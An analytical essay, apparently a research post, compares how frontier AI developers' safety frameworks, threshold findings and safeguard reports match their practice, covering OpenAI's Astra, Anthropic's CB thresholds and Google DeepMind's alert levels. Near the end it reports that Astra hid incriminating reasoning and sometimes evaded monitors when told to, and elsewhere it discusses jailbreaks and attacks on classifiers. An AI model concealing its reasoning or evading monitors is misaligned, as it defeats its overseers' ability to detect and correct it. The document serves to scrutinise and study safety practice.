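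The Future of Life Institute also concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It argued that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This is a reason to distrust executives' public statements, but it does not show whether the companies followed their frameworks.

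The institute repeats the exercise and keeps most of its indicators, so the index offers a rare chance to check whether companies are becoming more alike. Eight of the nine companies also received grades in winter 2025. If each letter is converted to its number, the eight had moved further apart by summer 2026, with the average gap between any two growing from about 0.7 points to 1.1. The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, converged on this measure, with their average gap shrinking from 0.7 to 0.5.

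Two editions are weak evidence of a trend, and letter grades are crude. xAI's score of 0.65 became an F, worth zero, though a slightly higher score would have earned a D-, worth 0.7. The institute also added two indicators between the editions. Companies can also converge by getting worse. OpenAI's grade fell while Meta's rose, and reviewers found that all four leading companies had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

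### How to score silence

All of these researchers had to decide what to do when a company had published nothing on a subject. Stelling and colleagues had a fairly easy decision, because silence is part of what they set out to measure. If a framework never mentions internal audit, the company has not committed itself to internal audit in that document, and 0% is the correct mark. The company may have made the commitment elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues did not score. A company may also have excellent auditors it has never written about. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate such a company, but argue that it should document these practices publicly.

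Wang and colleagues also gave a zero when they found no adequate evidence. In a study of conduct, such a zero could mean that the company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to make information public, so silence about the other seven was not itself a breach. The team excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, which they considered fairer because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. But the score therefore measures disclosure as well as conduct.

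Suppose company A keeps 80% of its promises and publishes evidence for half of those, while company B keeps 50% and publishes evidence for 90% of those. If a study counts only kept promises with published evidence, A scores 40% and B scores 45%, even though A keeps more of its promises.

Leaving the unknowns blank would avoid this error but make it impossible to rank the companies. OpenAI had adequate evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple for 4. If a company may have kept its promise wherever it scored zero, OpenAI's true score is between 83% and 100%, and Apple's is between 13% and 100%. Apple's could then be the higher score, although few people would expect it to be.

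It is more sensible to ask how likely a company would be to stay silent if it had done what it promised. A company that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws is very unlikely to stay silent about it, because it can hardly attract reports through a secret scheme. But it might not disclose the details of a programme for catching disloyal employees, because they could help those employees avoid being caught.

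Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is equally likely to have a given programme or not, and that companies never claim a programme they lack. If 95% of companies with reward schemes publicise them, a company's silence cuts the chance that it has one from 50% to about 5%. If only 20% of companies with insider-threat programmes publicise them, silence cuts the chance only to about 44%. Wang and colleagues scored silence as zero in both cases. The companies' low average for reporting flaws is therefore stronger evidence of poor conduct than their even lower average for protecting model weights.

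The incentive to publish probably also explains some of the high marks. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell them, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Some of the others may have run evaluations and chosen not to publish the results.

The Future of Life Institute dealt with companies' silence partly by choosing indicators that avoided the problem. It did not grade spending on security for model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids unfairly failing companies that are careful but secretive, but it leaves out one of the most important protections. The institute used its survey to fill other gaps and left the reviewers to judge whatever was still missing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any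 retaliation at those companies.

The survey also biases the scores, because answering it is one of the 37 indicators. A company that ignores the survey can lose marks both for not replying and for not supplying evidence. xAI did not reply in 2026, for the first time since the index began. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

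### Comparing a text ranking with a conduct ranking

Eight companies appear in both SaferAI's study of frameworks and the study of the White House commitments. The table ranks them on each, with tied companies given the average of their ranks. The White House study covers Google as a whole, while the framework belongs to Google DeepMind.

| Company | Framework score | Rank | White House score | Rank | Difference in rank |
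|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 80% | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 83% | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 67% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Google | 20% | 4 | 77% | 3 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 5.5 | 73% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 18% | 5.5 | 67% | 5.5 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7 | 50% | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8% | 8 | 43% | 8 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation uses the squared differences in rank, which add up to 11.5 here. With *n* companies, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1). For eight companies this is 1 − 69/504, or 0.86. Correcting for the ties does not change the second decimal place.

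The correlation of 0.86 is limited evidence that companies can be judged by their text, because it covers only eight companies. If they were a random sample from some larger group, the usual approximate 95% interval would run from 0.40 to 0.97, and they are not a random sample. The agreement also comes entirely from the top and bottom of the rankings. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both lists, and NVIDIA and Cohere come last in both. Among the four companies in between, the correlation is −0.06, which is effectively zero. In 2024, the text would therefore have helped an outsider tell Anthropic from Cohere, but not choose between Meta and Microsoft.

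Meta's position changes the most when companies are scored on more than the text of their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues rate its framework slightly above Google DeepMind's because it commits more explicitly to modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's often uses discretionary phrases. They note that AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on a broader range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can rise in a text ranking by replacing "may" with "will" in its framework, even if its practices stay the same.

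The choice of companies affects the result too. The table leaves out Inflection, which signed the White House and Seoul commitments but never published a framework. If Inflection received a zero for its missing text, it would come last on both lists, and the correlation would rise to 0.90.

The comparison is also a poor test of whether companies keep their word, because the evidence of conduct stops at the end of 2024 and most of the frameworks appeared or changed after that. At best it shows that companies that had already done more, or disclosed more, went on to write fuller frameworks. The promises also differed, since the White House commitments included subjects such as watermarking and climate research that have little to do with the frameworks.

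The 2026 index is closer in time, but only five companies appear in both it and the SaferAI study: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The correlation between the overall scores is 0.90, and they again differ only over Meta and Google DeepMind. Part of this agreement arises because the index takes its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. The correlation is 0.67 for the risk assessment grades, which are meant to reflect tests that companies have carried out. Neither correlation is very reliable, because there are only five companies and three of them are tied.

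The White House study is not a fully independent check either. Wang and colleagues included safety frameworks among the company documents they searched for evidence, so a company could earn points for conduct by writing a good framework. A large company with a busy policy team might also write a detailed framework and publish a lot about its safety work, and so do well on both lists without being any more careful than a competitor that publishes less.

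## Published decisions that a model has crossed a threshold

Under the if-then form, a developer's later safeguards and delays depend on whether it decides that a model has met the "if" condition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published such decisions since 2025. Each decision commits the company to a position on a real model, so it is closer to conduct than anything in the text of a framework. But these decisions are easy to misread because the companies express different degrees of confidence, their levels do not match, and Anthropic has rewritten thresholds as its models came closer to them.

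### OpenAI's findings, from High to Critical

In June 2025, OpenAI described the extra safeguards and tests it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. By late 2025 it had released GPT-5, which it treated as having reached that threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, the safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatic filters that checked conversations in real time, and enforcement against individual accounts.

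The next domain was cybersecurity, where OpenAI defines High as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and outsiders disputed whether the company had applied the required safeguards. OpenAI later placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level.

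A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in use. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

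On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text. It also found and used two zero-day flaws during the test.

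Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It linked previously unknown flaws into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the isolated area where it handles web pages, and ran commands on the computer itself. On the operating system, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control.

These results fit part of the first condition well, because Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in well-defended software. The published evidence is weaker for the parts about "many" systems and "all severity levels". It covers only a few targets, and OpenAI did not give a success rate for the expert-led tests or explain how much the experts steered the model. The company may have had more evidence than it published.

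The finding is still fairly credible because it had a downside for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. But a company can also gain from announcing that its model is exceptionally capable, so admitting danger is not purely against its interest.

### Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of how much the model helped people trying to acquire biological weapons, along with red-teaming by experts, long virology tasks and attempts to design DNA that would evade screening. The company concluded from these tests that it could not rule out that the model provided the level of help for which its policy required ASL-3.

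That policy dated from October 2024. The passage quoted in the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* defined the threshold as significantly helping people with basic science or engineering backgrounds to obtain, produce or deploy a weapon. Anthropic compared what such people could do using the model with what they could do using 2023's online resources, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

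Since rewriting its safety framework in 2026, Anthropic has used two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons. The table gives the company's findings on the models it has released since late May.

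| Date in 2026 | Model | Published finding |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Results "consistent with" help relevant to CB-1; CB-2 not crossed |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; CB-2 not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judged to have CB-1; short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
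| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not crossed |

The finding on Opus 4.8 rested largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos Preview did not reach CB-2, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Opus 4.8 was less capable overall, so the company ran only automated tests on it, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants.

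Opus 4.8 scored 47% on a virology test that includes images, while human experts averaged 22%. It also designed DNA fragments that evaded screening for seven of ten pathogens. A harder test required it to predict how RNA sequences would behave and then design better ones. It beat the 90th percentile of human participants at prediction but fell short of the 75th percentile at design. It trailed Mythos Preview on most measures, but predicted slightly better across the full set of sequences.

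Comparing each model with the last one saves work, but if every new model is only slightly better than one the company has already cleared, small gains could add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. New tests with people are a check on this, and Anthropic ran them for later models.

By September the argument still depended on the model's weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the failings that the company considered disqualifying, including some that limited its ability to stand in for rare experts.

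The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is more detailed but mixed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from exercises in which teams used the model to work on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of minor changes to existing work.

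Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but raises a fair objection to the method by asking what result would have shown that it had. Anthropic sets scores that count as notable on its automated tests, but exceeding them does not by itself settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A reader can see that Mythos 5.2 saved more time than Opus 5.5 and still gave poor advice, but cannot tell how much better the advice would have to be for the model to cross the threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no formula either. People at both companies weigh mixed evidence, and outsiders can more easily judge whether the conclusion is reasonable than whether another company would have reached it.

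### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them. An alert threshold is a test result that prompts the company to act before a model reaches the critical level. The company runs these tests regularly, changes how often it runs them as models improve, and adds other assessments when it needs more information.

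According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did not reach the first level in any of the domains Google DeepMind assessed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), cyberattacks, and machine-learning research. But it did reach the alert threshold for giving cyberattackers significant help. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on mitigations.

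This is useful evidence because it records how the company responded when a model came close to the critical level. A report of "not reached" would have left outsiders unable to tell whether the model was close or whether anyone was preparing. But the alert's usefulness depends on where the company sets it. An alert set very low would go off for harmless models, and one set just under the critical level would leave little time to act. Gemini 2.5 Pro preceded Astra by more than a year, so the two companies' findings on cyberattacks do not show whose model was more dangerous at a given time.

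### What "reached", "cannot rule out" and "treated as" mean

When OpenAI announced that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, it was making a claim about the model. Three and a half weeks earlier, it had used the words "cannot rule out", which describe its evidence. A company may be unable to rule out an ability that it thinks unlikely, especially if its tests are weak. A company that says a model is "treated as" having reached a level is describing its own response. It applies the safeguards for that level without saying how likely it thinks the model is to have reached it.

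Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. The first applies the safeguards whenever the chance is above 10%, so it announces that it is treating its model as having crossed. The second waits until the chance is above 50%, so it announces that its model has not crossed. Someone counting announcements would conclude that the first company's model was more dangerous, when the announcements differ only because the first company was more cautious.

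A finding of "not crossed" can also hide considerable doubt. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, it added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A table that recorded only whether each model had crossed the threshold would group Mythos 5 with models that could give no such help.

Small changes in wording may mean little. In July, Anthropic said it was treating Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In its 1 September summary for Mythos 5.1, it used firmer wording, judging that the model had them. Three weeks later it returned to "treat" for Opus 5.5, whose results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. The reported results don't explain why the company's confidence would have risen and then fallen.

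The precautionary phrases matter more for what companies do. OpenAI acted before it was certain about Astra. By 7 August it was monitoring the model's actions and reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent, and was pausing internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also acted on doubt when they strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025. If a company acts on doubt, its wording matters less for safety than its rule for how much doubt is enough. None of the three has published that rule as a probability.

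Acting early also reduces what outsiders learn. Anthropic explained that once it has the protections a threshold calls for, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed that threshold, since the answer matters less to its overall view of risk. This is a sensible use of staff time, but when model after model is "treated as CB-1", outsiders learn little about how far beyond the threshold each one may be.

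Developers can have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when the required safeguards do not yet exist. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold could have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports the company's own argument that this gave it such an incentive. A "not crossed" finding therefore deserves more scrutiny when the opposite finding would have placed heavy demands on the developer.

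### Whether the companies' levels match

The levels are easiest to compare in biology, because all three companies have a threshold for it. The first three rows of the table cover the lower levels.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Baseline | Company's stated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 | High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
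| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon with potential for catastrophic damage, and using it | None in the current definition; online resources of 2023 in the 2024 version | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN Uplift Level 1 | People with modest skills or resources | Causing mass harm with a weapon | A world without generative AI | Review of the safety argument before release |
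| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle unaided | None in the definition | Halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and using a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | ASL-3 protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |

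OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds look nearly identical, and in many cases a model that crossed one would cross the other. But High covers helping a novice create a threat, while CB-1 covers helping to make or obtain a weapon and also to use it. A model that gave excellent help in growing a pathogen but none in spreading it might therefore reach High and not CB-1.

The baseline matters too, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the two dates the companies have used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 2% chance with the best AI models of 2023, and a 3% chance with a new model. The new model triples the risk relative to 2021 but raises it by only half relative to 2023. Two companies with the same test results and the same idea of what counts as significant could therefore reach different findings,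 with the company using the older baseline more likely to find that the model has crossed the threshold.

The upper levels have less in common. A model that helped a world-leading virologist design a new pathogen could be Critical at OpenAI because it would enable an expert, but it might not reach CB-2 because it would not replace that expert. A model that could produce a known, regulated agent with no human involvement would be Critical at OpenAI but outside CB-2, which covers only new weapons.

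The consequences of the two findings differ even more. A Critical finding in biology would halt development at OpenAI, while a CB-2 finding would lead Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. The burden of the required safeguards is therefore a weaker explanation for any reluctance to declare CB-2 than for any reluctance to declare Critical.

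OpenAI and Google DeepMind use "critical" differently. At OpenAI, Critical is the upper of two levels. Google DeepMind calls every threshold a critical capability level, including the first, which in biology is closer to OpenAI's High. A report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level would therefore mean something quite different from a report that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached Critical.

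Thresholds also differ outside biology. For AI that speeds up AI research, one version of OpenAI's Critical level is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The companies measure progress differently, but a threefold speed-up would be well above Anthropic's figure and well below OpenAI's.

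In other cases, developers label models differently but respond similarly. Anthropic has never declared that a model crossed CB-2, but it has given two models broader protection, which is most of what its policy prescribes for a model that does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5, the widely available version of Mythos 5, launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic later released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded safeguards.

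Cybersecurity is a second example. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and planned to limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so it has no threshold there for a model to cross. It still tests for these abilities and restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its two newest releases as the same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable and an application process for Mythos. In this domain, the companies differ much less in who can use their models than in their threshold findings.

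### Thresholds rewritten as models neared them

A threshold constrains a company only if the company does not move it when a model gets close. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity passes this test. The company published the definition in April 2025 and used almost the same words in August and September 2026, leaving out only the qualification that the model may use tools.

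In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself autonomously as a threshold that required stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out the threats, and no longer thought that abilities at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards. It also changed the threshold for weapons. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company had not explained why it substantially changed the ASL-3 threshold, and that the new policy specified hardly anything in advance.

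In early 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and removed AI R&D-4.

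Williams and Freund explain that the rewrite kept only the higher of the two research thresholds and dropped the obligation to produce such a case. They still had some sympathy for the rewrite as a whole. They think a company does better to admit the limits on what it will do than to keep commitments it would not follow, and that the new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. But the rewrite removed the threshold that would have required Anthropic to announce when its models could replace a junior researcher.

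The most contested change, made on 26 May 2026, was to the CB-2 threshold. It previously covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main barrier to such weapons. To meet the new threshold, a model must enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job, from design to dissemination, without the help it would otherwise need from one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

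Anthropic's policy log records the change as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic called it a clarification of what it had always meant, and argued that its reasons for clearing earlier models under the old wording would also clear them under the new. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the threshold as "updated". The system card shows the old and new wording side by side, which is more disclosure than many of the changes that Zhu traced received. But Anthropic did not acknowledge that the threshold had become harder to reach, so the change would probably count as unannounced under Zhu's strict standard.

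In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that this weakened the policy, since the new threshold was strictly harder to cross. The old wording counted any kind of significant help, while the new one counts only help that replaces a top specialist, which assumes that a shortage of such people is the only barrier that matters. A model might help a capable team work much faster or avoid many mistakes without replacing anyone.

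The objection is right about the kind of help required but overstated, because the change also lowered the threshold for damage. The old wording required weapons with potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new wording includes weapons with comparable effects. A model that could replace a leading specialist, but only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, would cross the new threshold and not the old one. That case seems less likely to arise first than a model that greatly helps experts without replacing them, so in practice Mowshowitz is probably correct that Anthropic made a finding of CB-2 less likely.

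The change probably made no difference for Opus 4.8. The weaknesses that Anthropic had found in the stronger Mythos Preview, such as poor strategic judgment, would count against finding that a model had crossed either version of the threshold. The effect on Mythos 5, released two weeks after the change, is less clear. Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording the company had just dropped. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be, which Anthropic's statement does not specify. Since companies test models before releasing them, Anthropic may well have known something about Mythos 5's abilities when it revised the threshold. That does not establish a motive, and the safeguards on Fable 5 suggest that the company was not trying to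 avoid protecting the model.

Anthropic has also kept adjusting its remaining research threshold. In April it specified that a doubling of progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if the overall rate of progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. It conceded that this has been difficult to define measurably.

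In September Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not produced a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and that outside testing was consistent with this. The outside testers were more reserved. METR (2026) had used five tasks over ten business days, and specified that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". In November Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz rejected this, citing a METR estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Under the July wording of the threshold, a speed-up of that size would not be enough by itself, because overall progress would also have to be accelerating. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that AI has changed research inside Anthropic than that the company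 misread its own rule.

Companies wrote many of these thresholds before they understood the threats, so forbidding all changes would not solve the problem. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to trigger it, even if keeping the old rule seems pointless and has drawbacks. But Mowshowitz expects developers to revise or ignore a threshold if a model that seems harmless technically crosses it, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. A company could make its revisions easier to trust by publishing whether its next model crosses the threshold under both the old definition and the new one.

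## Published reports on safeguards

Once a developer decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or might have crossed one, outsiders can look at the safeguards that follow. A safeguard report is closer to practice than a framework because it describes the protections on a real model and how the developer tested them, but the developer still writes it and chooses what to include. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, during which it had published a reassuring assessment of the same protections.

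### What a developer can claim about a protection

A developer can claim that a protection exists, that it covers all relevant use, that it works in tests, or that it lowers risk. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a filter against weapons questions may run only on the company's public app, or it may run everywhere but miss most of the questions it should stop. Even a filter that stops nearly everything testers try may barely lower the risk if the people it blocks can get the same help elsewhere.

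Even a small gap in a safeguard's coverage can make it much less effective than its test results suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter runs on 99% of a model's traffic and stops 95% of the dangerous requests in that traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across all traffic, the filter stops about 94% of them. If half of them are in the unfiltered 1%, it stops fewer than half. The developer could truthfully publish the 99% and 95% figures in either case.

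Anthropic's account of its defences against distillation shows that readers learn more when a company addresses these claims separately. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, and the copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that Anthropic summarises some of the text its models produce while working, which makes that text less useful for training. To test its defences, the company trained base models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cyberattack ability, but the biology results were mixed. As of mid-July the defences applied only to Claude Fable 5, and a bug had weakened one of them for a few days after that model's launch. Anthropic described their resistance to deliberate bypass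 as "not yet highly robust". Readers therefore know roughly where the defences apply and how well they performed, but not how many copies they prevented.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under them. It had outlined the design the previous October in a plan it called non-binding. Under that plan, real-time classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers, would block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic would also monitor conversations afterwards, and a response team would deal with newly discovered jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Customers who needed looser safeguards, such as safety testers, would go through access controls, with Anthropic vetting each for trustworthiness and the benefit of their work.

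ASL-3 also includes a security standard meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, the same month it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic could then truthfully announce that it met the standard, but the standard required less than it had a month earlier.

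According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 Risk Report stated that under the standard, Anthropic aims to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown chains of flaws. It added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of stopping those attackers too. The company listed ten security controls but redacted caveats on six of them. Outsiders can therefore credit Anthropic with having the controls, but they cannot tell which six have caveats.

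Anthropic has relied heavily on bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, for evidence that its biological classifiers work. It later built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anthropic used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 pairings of question and classifier. The automated attacker matched the best human submission in one pairing and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

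This result is evidence about the attacker, not a success rate for the classifiers. How well a safeguard performs in a test depends partly on who tests it. Because a stronger tester was possible, the result should lower confidence in any earlier assurance based on bounty hunters finding little, and it should make future tests more informative. Mowshowitz drew a similar lesson from the August report, in which the UK AI Security Institute appeared much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

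There is much less evidence that the protections lower risk. In September, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to estimate how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Such cases can show that the company detects some misuse, but not what share it misses. A longer list next year could mean better detection or more attackers.

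How much a safeguard reduces risk also depends on what other developers do. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic distinguished between the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A filter may do little to reduce the added risk if attackers can use another company's unfiltered model, but it could greatly reduce the industry-wide risk if every developer adopted one.

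### OpenAI's figures for Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of the time on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier model. Failures to refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if the two models faced equally difficult attacks. Real attackers would not necessarily succeed 8.5% of the time, because developers choose test prompts that are difficult and a model that fails to refuse may still give a useless answer.

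An attacker could also try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. To guard against repeated attempts, OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The refusal rate alone doesn't show how much that would help.

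OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. These checks can show whether old weaknesses have returned, but a developer can train against attacks it already knows, so good results may not carry over to new ones. OpenAI partly addressed this by running new rounds with its latest automated attackers, and it used internal and external testers.

OpenAI's monitoring of Astra has very wide coverage, but the company also found evidence that the new model could make monitoring less reliable. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. It had already introduced similar monitoring inside the company. In testing, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors,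 it sometimes succeeded.

That evidence came mainly from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade detection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Either better behaviour or better concealment could explain the difference. Astra respected security boundaries more often in the other alignment tests, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

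### Whether the results are comparable

The most specific results from the two companies have little in common.

| Result | What the company tested | Point of comparison | What counted as a better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's refusal rate | Responses to cyber jailbreaks | An earlier OpenAI model | More refusals |
| Astra's conduct in a simulation | More than 54,000 internal coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer flags for serious misbehaviour |
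| Anthropic's automated attacker | Eight biology questions on three generations of classifiers | The best human submission | A stronger attack |

OpenAI's refusal rate and Anthropic's red-teaming result come from different tests and use different baselines. A higher refusal rate means a better defence, while more wins for Anthropic's attacker mean a better way of finding weaknesses. OpenAI's two results both compare a model with the company's earlier ones, but one is about people misusing the model and the other is about the model misbehaving.

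Google DeepMind's response to Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber alert is even harder to compare with these results. It is evidence of preparation, but a company can speed up work on a protection before it has one to test. Because the model was still below the critical level, not having a tested safeguard would not by itself count against the company.

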